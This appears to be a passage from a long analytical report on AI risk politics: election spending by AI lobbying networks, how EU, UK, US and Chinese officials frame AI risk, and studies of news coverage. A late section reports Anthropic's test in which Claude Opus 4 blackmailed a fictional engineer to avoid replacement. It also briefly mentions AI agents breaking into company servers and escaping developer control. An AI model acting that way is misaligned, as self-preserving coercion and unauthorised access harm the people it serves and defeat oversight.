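The election results also show that spending totals are a poor measure of effect. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Democrats did well nationally, so AI money may have made little difference either way.

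Success rates are no better as evidence. PaidForPolitics calculates that in the general-election races called by then, 69 per cent of the lighter-regulation side's money had backed the winner, against 77 per cent of the other side's. But Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won without help. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October.

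Some of the spending may have hurt its donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and that an aide to Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway regretted giving. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. It even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

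The largest contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, was a candidate. Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First's side spent $15 million for him, more than half its total for the election cycle. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue.

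## How governments name and rank AI risks

Officials rarely have to buy publicity, because journalists report it when a president gives a speech about AI or a minister renames an institute. They can also back their words with public money. Their own interests include investment, votes and an advantage over rival states. Four questions make officials' statements easier to compare: which danger do they name, who do they say is threatened, who do they present as the protector, and what measure do they then defend?

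### The European Union: from unsafe products to extinction

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act. The Commission's accompanying *Impact Assessment* (2021) listed six main problems with AI. The first two were risks to people's safety and violations of their fundamental rights. The examples were small in scale, such as a medical scanner that misdiagnoses patients unlike those in its training data, or a factory robot that injures someone because its designers programmed it only to work fast. The other four were authorities without adequate powers, businesses unsure which rules applied to them, public mistrust, and a European market split by different national rules.

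These problems included public mistrust but, as Kayser-Bril observed, not societal collapse. Mistrust was included because the European Commission feared it would slow AI development in Europe and make the economy less competitive. The Commission thus presented AI as a threat to citizens, citizens' doubts as a threat to businesses, and regulation as the remedy for both. In a policy paper from the same package, it promised an "ecosystem of trust".

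In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She presented AI as a threat to humanity, and Europe and its partners as leading the effort to guard against it. She asked Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed, and called for a global AI panel modelled on the climate science panel, with technology companies among its members. She also announced, strangely for a speech that warned of extinction, that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

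The speech may not be the turning point Kayser-Bril takes it for, because he compares it with a very different kind of document. The impact assessment had to justify a law about products on the European market, and it excluded purely military AI. A Commission official who privately feared extinction in 2021 would have had little reason to put it in that table, whereas a president addressing Parliament can mention whatever seems urgent. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), which used software to sort EU policy texts by topic, found a different change. Before the AI Act, the texts dealt mostly with ethics, data and risks to vulnerable groups, and afterwards more with enforcement and paperwork.

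Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and think the idea has begun to influence European policy. They cite von der Leyen's speech and Yoshua Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. His appointment is the better evidence, because the chair of a drafting group can affect what officials ask companies to do.

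### The United Kingdom: from safety to security

Six weeks after von der Leyen's speech, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence about extinction. He said humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely. But he told the public not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test the most advanced models so that companies were not "marking their own homework".

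In November 2023 Sunak hosted governments and AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes one of the main arguments that AI poses an existential risk, describes the summit as an attempt to address that risk. The EU and more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a broader declaration there, in which they warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models but also mentioned bias and privacy.

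In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic claims about AI were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee also warned that the government's reliance on industry expertise could lead to regulatory capture. But its members feared that a narrow focus on safety would make Britain miss an AI "goldrush". They therefore played down apocalyptic risks partly for the sake of growth, although their conclusion may still have been a fair reading of the evidence.

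A year later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. The word "security" suggests misuse by an enemy or a criminal, while "safety" covers harm from a system that malfunctions. Sunak had spoken of a threat to humanity, but the government now described a threat to British citizens and institutions. It also presented security as a way to boost economic growth.

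The government gave fraud and sexual abuse more prominence and bias less, though all three are everyday harms, so the change was not simply a choice between catastrophic risk and everyday harms. Kyle also said that the institute's work would stay the same. *The Stories We Govern By*, which discusses the institute's documents from 2025, found that loss of control, misuse and bias were all still on its agenda. The institute's research therefore changed less than its new name suggested.

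### The United States: three vocabularies in three years

On the day the Bletchley summit opened, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London that extended the word "existential" to everyday harms. She asked whether it is not existential for an older man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Brian Chen's *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats against individuals and vulnerable groups. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), whose title promised "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. The order presented the government as a protector that would work through tests, standards and reports.

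Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought this was smart politics because it gave both camps something, but he also thought it might weaken critics of everyday harms. If campaigners have to present every complaint as a safety problem, they may win audits and reporting requirements but lose the chance to ask whether employers should monitor workers at all.

He takes his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence", meaning white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made police violence look acceptable as long as officers followed procedure, so reformers ended up modernising police departments. A word as broad as "safety" does carry this danger, but the analogy depends on officials continuing to use the word, and American officials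 soon stopped.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The title of his replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", implied that the danger was now losing the country's lead through regulation. That June his administration renamed the American counterpart of the British institute, replacing "safety" in its name with "standards and innovation".

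Trump's adviser David Sacks accused people who warned of catastrophe of manufacturing the risk. In 2025 he described a "Doomer Industrial Complex", echoing President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex", and accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The phrase refers to the donors and campaign groups that Weiss-Blatt had mapped, but it also implies that they invented the danger, which funding records cannot prove.

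By September 2026 the administration had a more specific opponent in effective altruism, a movement founded by academics in Britain whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them work on AI safety, some inside the leading AI companies, because they think advanced AI could destroy humanity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous".

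In this account, the nation's own moralists threaten it. Forlini attributes the attacks to fears that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. Trump had just rejected an international slowdown, despite warnings from Amodei and Altman. These motives are plausible, but they are Forlini's interpretation, and some officials may simply think the movement's arguments are wrong. Effective altruists are mostly left-leaning, young and highly educated, according to surveys. That makes them easy to caricature, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can control an advanced AI system.

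### "Super Intelligence" and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump gathered the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

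The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, so the government was acknowledging some danger. But the accord made the companies responsible for protecting the public from their own products. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but called it only "a start". In December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the accord was more than symbolic.

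Basu summarises the terms as an instruction to "project optimism". Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, by contrast, had warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies can be sued for concealing risks from investors, but not for sounding optimistic at the White House. The two texts may therefore reflect the incentives of each occasion more than what Anthropic's executives believed that week.

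Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", left existing legal definitions alone (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump explained the change by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In early December some agencies were still saying "AI", although Trump had called people who avoided the new term "the enemy".

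AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. People who worry about extinction have such a system in mind. Under the order, the word also covers software that sorts a federal agency's mail. This could make ordinary software seem more powerful than it is, as critics say the companies' warnings do. It could also make the word less alarming, because a campaigner who demands a ban on superintelligence now appears to want to ban mail-sorting software too. Trump added that the technology might sometimes be "too super", and that "a little bit" of care was needed.

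### China: one word for safety and security

Chinese officials present AI safety to other countries as a shared concern. In October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to remain under human control and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries. In this account, the danger is that a few rich countries will keep AI for themselves at the expense of developing countries, which would be protected by international institutions that give them a larger say. Such institutions would also weaken the case for restricting China's supply of chips.

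*AI's greatest risk* (2025), an Inquirer article by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments now compete to define AI risk. In its account, America's emphasis on existential risk from frontier (most advanced) models makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics takes advantage of its experience as a regulator. The article describes China's position as the view that AI safety is "a global public good", and argues that this emphasis on sharing challenges Western dominance.

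The article applies the idea of risk manufacturing to states and is unusually frank in including China. But it first appeared in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, and it describes China as serving humanity's common interests and the other states as serving their own. Its description of the United States was also out of date by September 2025, because the Trump administration had already rejected warnings of existential risk.

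Chinese officials put more emphasis on order. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), they worry about AI that produces "unhealthy" or "illegal" information. Some also name dangers familiar to Western researchers. Under Chinese guidance quoted in the paper, companies should be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence.

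Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured these differences in policy texts from the EU, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They counted which words appeared within 15 words of each other, and scored each pair by how much more often the words occurred together than chance would predict. If P(a) and P(b) are the shares of text windows that contain each word, and P(a,b) is the share that contain both, the score is

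ln[P(a,b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ −ln P(a,b).

A score of 0 means the words are unrelated, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. For example, if "safety" and "health" each appear in 10 per cent of windows and appear together in 5 per cent, the score is ln 5 ÷ ln 20, or about 0.54.

The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU's texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24). Robustness is an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working under strain. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, so a summit declaration about "AI safety" may reflect less agreement than it seems to.

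Part of the difference comes from the languages. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese text about national security counts as a text about safety, while an English one may not. This also makes it awkward to translate Britain's change from a Safety Institute to a Security Institute into Chinese. The American texts include Biden's order, so their association with robustness is weak evidence about Trump's policies.

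### Survival talk and ordinary measures

Guo and Zhang's results point against their own premise that all three governments have already securitised AI, meaning that they have used talk of survival to justify exceptional measures. The most influential terms in the EU's network were "conformity assessment" and "notified body", which are part of Europe's routine certification of products such as lifts and toys. In the American network, they were "education" and "employment".

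The leaders who spoke of extinction did not ask for emergency powers. Von der Leyen wanted Parliament to finish a bill, and Sunak wanted to test models before regulating them. Biden came closest, because his order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to report on their most powerful models, though reporting is a modest duty by the standards of emergency law.

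The theory fits rivalry between states better. American officials justify removing rules at home and restricting trade in chips by saying that the country could fall behind China. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts visa limits for Chinese AI researchers as another case of successful securitisation. It argues that claims about threats succeed most easily when the audience has no direct experience to compare them with. Nobody has lived through an AI arms race, whereas doctors who use AI every day can judge a frightening story about medical AI from experience.

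That reasoning should also apply to extinction, which nobody has experienced either. Yet the two threats have led to different measures, perhaps because of who would bear the cost. Acting on the fear of China means fewer rules for companies and more money for the armed forces, while acting on the fear of extinction means delaying profitable products. No study has tested this explanation, but it fits interest theories of regulation.

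Governments can describe AI risk in terms of foreign enemies without adopting strong measures. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's text refers to "theft by adversaries" and American "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). But its main arrangement for new models was voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, companies could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order ruled out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence.

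### Three stories that officials borrow

Officials took much of this vocabulary from people outside government. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, uses four dimensions to compare one manifesto from each of the three camps in the AI debate. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, represents the existential-risk camp. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists, and the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022 represents the critical scholars.

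| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments can halt development | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may refuse it |
| Social order and values | Everyone loses if superintelligence goes wrong; survival comes first | Entrepreneurs drive progress; regulators obstruct it | Affected people share authorship, power and pay |
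| Role of science and technology | Research passes out of human hands | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and not building is an option |
| Inevitability and human choice | Disaster is nearly certain without global action | Free markets are the only route to prosperity | AI deepens inequality unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding, shown in the last row, is that all three texts describe a future that is more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They think this leaves too little room for policies that officials could test and adjust. They see the same habit in government. The EU sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance, as if the risks would stay the same wherever people used the systems. Biden's order singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, as if danger grew with computing power. Trump's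 early orders treated American dominance as a goal that regulation could only delay.

The finding partly reflects Oldenburg and Papyshev's choice of texts. Manifestos are written to persuade people to act, so nearly all of them predict bad outcomes if people do not. A warning that disaster will follow unless governments intervene also implies that governments can intervene, so it is not fatalistic. One text cannot represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. They also say that they cannot tell whether the stories reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews to find out. Their study shows a resemblance between manifestos and policies but does not establish that one produced the other.

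Distinguishing between the camps prevents some mistakes. Andreessen's manifesto treats warnings of existential risk as an enemy of progress, and the Trump administration attacked the people who make them. If Andreessen influenced policy, he probably pushed it away from the existential-risk agenda. Yet Bareis and colleagues write that the ties between Vice-President JD Vance, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel helped to bring that agenda into the centre of American policy.

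### When a ranking looks like a measurement

The EU's approach to AI is "risk-based", meaning that officials put the strictest rules on the uses they consider most dangerous and leave the rest mostly alone. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of this method to Britain in the 1990s, where politicians thought too many rules were burdening industry. Regulators have since applied it to food, banking and medicine.

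Fry draws on a list of a risk-based regulator's tasks by the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie each category to rules and resources. Only the assessment is mainly technical. Fry argues that the language of risk hides the political choices in the other tasks and tends to favour groups whose interests already count for most.

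An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Regulators often calculate risk as the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that biased hiring software wrongly rejects 20,000 people every year, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people is 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected number of deaths from the catastrophe is

10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 100 a year.

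Regulators can apply the same formula correctly and still rank the two risks differently. Counting everyone harmed puts the hiring software first, by 20,000 to 100, while counting only deaths puts the catastrophe first, by 100 to none. A regulator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 will expect 100,000 deaths a year and rank it first on either measure. Fry adds that nobody can calculate the probabilities for some AI systems, so a number would make a guess look like a measurement.

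Other critics object to what a ranking leaves out. When the Commission proposed its rules in 2021, experts told Computer Weekly that the rules were a step in the right direction but failed to address the imbalance of power between the people who build and use AI and the people subject to it. People assessing risk can check whether a company's staff-monitoring system makes mistakes, but they are less likely to question whether the company should have that much power over its staff, because an accurate system passes the test.

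The critique applies to both sides of the debate over extinction, since either can present its priorities as the result of a calculation. But regulators with limited staff have to set priorities, and an approach based on rights would also require someone to decide whose rights prevail when they conflict. Publishing a ranking at least lets critics dispute it. The Commission's list of problems, for example, has a column for the groups each problem concerns. For violations of fundamental rights, the column names citizens and whole groups in society, and then the users of AI systems who might be liable for the violations. Because the Commission put this in writing, anyone can object to its listing potential offenders beside their victims.

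## Which AI risks appear in the news and on social media

Most people learn about AI's dangers from the news and social media, not from impact assessments or executive orders. Researchers have therefore collected thousands of articles and posts and sorted them by the dangers they mention. The results depend heavily on the choice of texts and categories.

### How extinction entered public talk

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that people mostly associated AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, although no disaster had prompted it. They concluded that experts who took public positions were the "real movers" of the change.

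In the summer of 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might escape human control. In October Elon Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

In a 2019 article, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos argued that such prestigious commentators had extended the authority they earned in one field to another. Hawking was an expert on black holes, and Musk on running companies. But some AI researchers shared their concern. In May 2014 Hawking wrote a newspaper article on the subject with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook.

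In this case the first signal came from predictions, which journalists and Twitter users passed on, whereas in most examples of social amplification it comes from an accident. AI was improving quickly in those years, and the experts and the public may have been reacting to the same progress, so timing alone doesn't prove that the experts caused the change. Twitter users are also not typical of the public, but newspapers took up AI risk at about the same time. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the Wall Street Journal published few articles on AI risk before 2016 but has covered it persistently since, although that count includes all AI risk, not just extinction.

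### Which harms the news reports most

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find and summarise the harms in each article, and it found at least one in 16,312 of them. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

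| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, instructions for making weapons |
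| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, use of energy and water |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can mention several risks. Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. The share for existential risk also leaves out articles that reported no harm at all. As a share of all the AI articles in the sample, it was only about

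0.0724 × 16,312 ÷ 42,853 ≈ 2.8 per cent.

These figures are approximate. When the researchers compared the model's sorting with their own, they found that it had put 14.6 per cent of the harms in a plainly wrong category. They left out of the ranking six categories that the model handled badly, including the concentration of power, a harm that many critics of AI companies care about most. The table also splits catastrophic risk between rows, since it counts instructions for building a biological weapon as a content safety problem. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

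Existential risk got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, where it appeared in about 9 per cent of articles, and the least in Africa. It was also more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent). Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm more than three times as often as right-leaning ones.

### When outlets mean different things by "bias"

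Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked more closely at political differences in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted the harms in 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven categories devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. GPT-4o did better with these categories and closely matched the researchers' own sorting of 300 harms. But the study covers the same period as the first and uses a similar method, so it is not independent confirmation.

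News coverage emphasised different risks in different countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles but 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. Among American outlets, those on the right reported discrimination and toxic content most often, in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent for those on the left.

The content of the articles helps explain this surprising result. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour. A total for "discrimination" combines these complaints, although the people who made them would probably disagree about what to fix. The right-leaning group was also small, with fewer than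 500 articles.

This study includes extinction in a broad category for safety, failures and limitations. The category appeared in 20.0 per cent of American articles, but that figure does not show how many discussed extinction. Within the category, left-leaning outlets wrote about problems such as ChatGPT's weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

### Who writes about long-term risk

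Outsiders have more room to raise a danger in opinion articles than in news reports. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were mainly about AI. Three native speakers judged that the central argument concerned a concrete, short-term risk in 31 articles, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk in 11, and no risk in 32.

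Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, people who worked in both industry and academia wrote two, and people from industry alone wrote one. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote about long-term risk, but none of the computer scientists did. This fits Galanos's argument about people speaking outside their field, at least in Sweden. Elsewhere, computer scientists such as Hinton and Bengio have been among the most prominent people to warn of extinction.

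One mathematician wrote four of the long-term articles. Without those four, the long-term share falls from 11 of 74 (15 per cent) to 7 of 70 (10 per cent). One persistent author can noticeably change what the debate in a small country appears to be about.

The Swedish articles also provide some evidence on the distraction claim. After ChatGPT appeared, articles about both kinds of risk became more common, but those about short-term risk increased more. Talk of extinction therefore did not displace everyday harms from the opinion pages, although without it there might have been even more articles about them. One of the 74 articles, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", made the distraction claim itself. Moa Johansson co-wrote both that article and the study, so another member of the research team classified the article.

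### Whether catastrophe dominates the coverage

None of these counts shows catastrophe dominating the coverage, and much AI news is not about danger. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 47 per cent of 498 Danish articles as positive and 32 per cent as neutral. It covered only companies' use of AI, which probably attracts more favourable stories than its use in crime or politics.

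*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a more cautious tone in three leading American dailies, but the papers emphasised current effects over speculative futures. Before ChatGPT, too, news coverage of risks mostly concerned familiar harms. In *How news media frame data risks*, Nguyen (2023) examined 5,423 articles on AI and big data in American and British outlets between 2010 and 2021. The risks he identified were surveillance, algorithmic discrimination, cybersecurity and false information.

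Some studies would miss discussion of extinction even if it were common. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 South Korean news articles from January 2023 to June 2024 that mentioned generative AI, and 68,393 of the most popular reader comments. They used software to group texts with similar wording into topics. The largest topics in the news concerned business, robots, semiconductors and the stock market. They then compared the wording of each topic with the definitions of 22 known risks. Extinction was not among these risks, so it could not appear in the results.

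Their comparison also measures whether texts share a subject more than whether they express fear. An article saying that AI will help criminals hack banks and one saying that such fears are silly would both resemble the definition of "cybersecurity". The software also grouped texts loosely. In one of the researchers' examples, a comment compared ChatGPT to *The Terminator*, with machines keeping humans as servants, but the software grouped it under cryptocurrency losses.

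Vivid comparisons may also make catastrophe seem more common in the news than it is, because a reader may remember one better than ten articles about office software. A study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change in all three newspapers it examined.

### Gloomy news in general

North American news coverage sounds more worried than coverage elsewhere, whether or not the subject is AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that mentioned it only in passing or matched the search by accident, such as articles about Air India. The articles came from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models judged each article's tone and summarised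 the lesson it seemed to teach.

About 33 per cent of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at about 41 per cent. The regional difference in AI coverage is therefore weak evidence that campaigners or companies frightened Americans about AI.

North American AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to contain a cautionary lesson. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They infer that a general habit of negative reporting explains much of the difference. But an article may be negative because it warns about AI, in which case controlling for tone removes some of the caution they wanted to measure. The comparison with other news is therefore the better evidence.

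### Counts that include 2026

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets from January to June 2026. Sanchis works for CARMA, a media-monitoring company that advises businesses on their reputations. The report tracked 16 common storylines. The four most frequent were that AI boosts productivity, that it needs guardrails, that it is a trusted partner and that countries are in an arms race over it. Neither existential threat nor discrimination was among them.

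Even so, the negative share of coverage rose from 13 per cent in 2025 to 28 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the positive share fell from 57 to 47 per cent. In 2025 the main worry in the news was that humans would lose oversight of AI, but in 2026 attention moved towards cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. If talk of losing control were steadily crowding out present harms, we would expect the opposite shift.

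Some everyday harms still got little attention. Bias made up 3 per cent of the objections to AI that Sanchis counted, against 13 per cent for job losses and 9 per cent for monopoly power. A vague category called "ethical concerns" made up 32 per cent and may include some complaints about bias. These figures end before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown in September, so extinction may well have taken up a larger share of the news that autumn.

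The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a broader database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,438 events by late November 2026. Software retrieves news events with AI-related tags, and language models help classify them, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An "incident" has already caused harm, while a "hazard" plausibly could. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news than before.

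The total of 19,438 includes predictions, so it is not a count of injuries or accidents. Six of the eight entries dated 27 November 2026 were hazards, including a bank's forecast that AI could displace 24 million workers and safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic's warning of catastrophe by 2027. The database recorded Jurkovic's prediction as an event, and it was the only one of the eight entries about catastrophe from advanced AI. The total would rise if companies and campaigners made more predictions, even if AI harmed nobody else.

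### How a blackmail test became a headline

A test that Anthropic published in May 2025 shows how public accounts of a result can leave out the conditions that produced it. The test appeared in a long safety document released with the model Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

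Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Claude little choice except to accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer. Even when the emails implied that the new model shared its values, Claude attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. When the scenario offered more options, Claude strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to people in charge.

Headlines typically reduced this to the claim that an AI had turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Many articles explained further down that Anthropic had made up the company and the affair. But people who saw only the headline could easily conclude that a chatbot had threatened a real engineer, or that it would do so 84 per cent of the time. The test measured how often the model chose blackmail after the testers had put it in that position. The chance of it happening in ordinary use is

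chance of such a situation × chance of blackmail in that situation.

If one AI assistant in 100,000 ever faced a similar situation, and the 84% rate from the test held, about 1 assistant in 119,000 would behave this way (0.00001 × 0.84). Nobody knows how often such situations occur, but they could become more common as companies give AI agents access to more email and more authority.

Anthropic benefits from a reputation for candour about danger, but its document included the conditions that the headlines left out. A short headline has no room for them, and blackmail makes a better story than an experiment that restricted the model's options. Ordinary newsroom habits are enough to explain the omission, as with Grok's supposed apology.

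The headlines made the event sound more real than it was, but they didn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. In June 2025 Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, and models from every company sometimes chose blackmail or other harmful actions. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's servers, so constructed tests are not the only evidence that AI systems can act against people's wishes.

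### Why some harms become news

Journalists find it easier to report a harm that happens to a particular person on a particular day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a deepfake video that circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election and falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The story had a well-known victim, a video to show and an upcoming election that made it urgent. Biased hiring software may harm far more people, but it is harder to report on because it rejects applicants one at a time and most never learn why.

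Reporters can make such harms visible by investigating them. Allaham and colleagues credit journalists with drawing attention to COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and to the Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Reporters can also use a single case to explain a wider problem, such as errors in facial recognition software. In one such case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after the software wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect.

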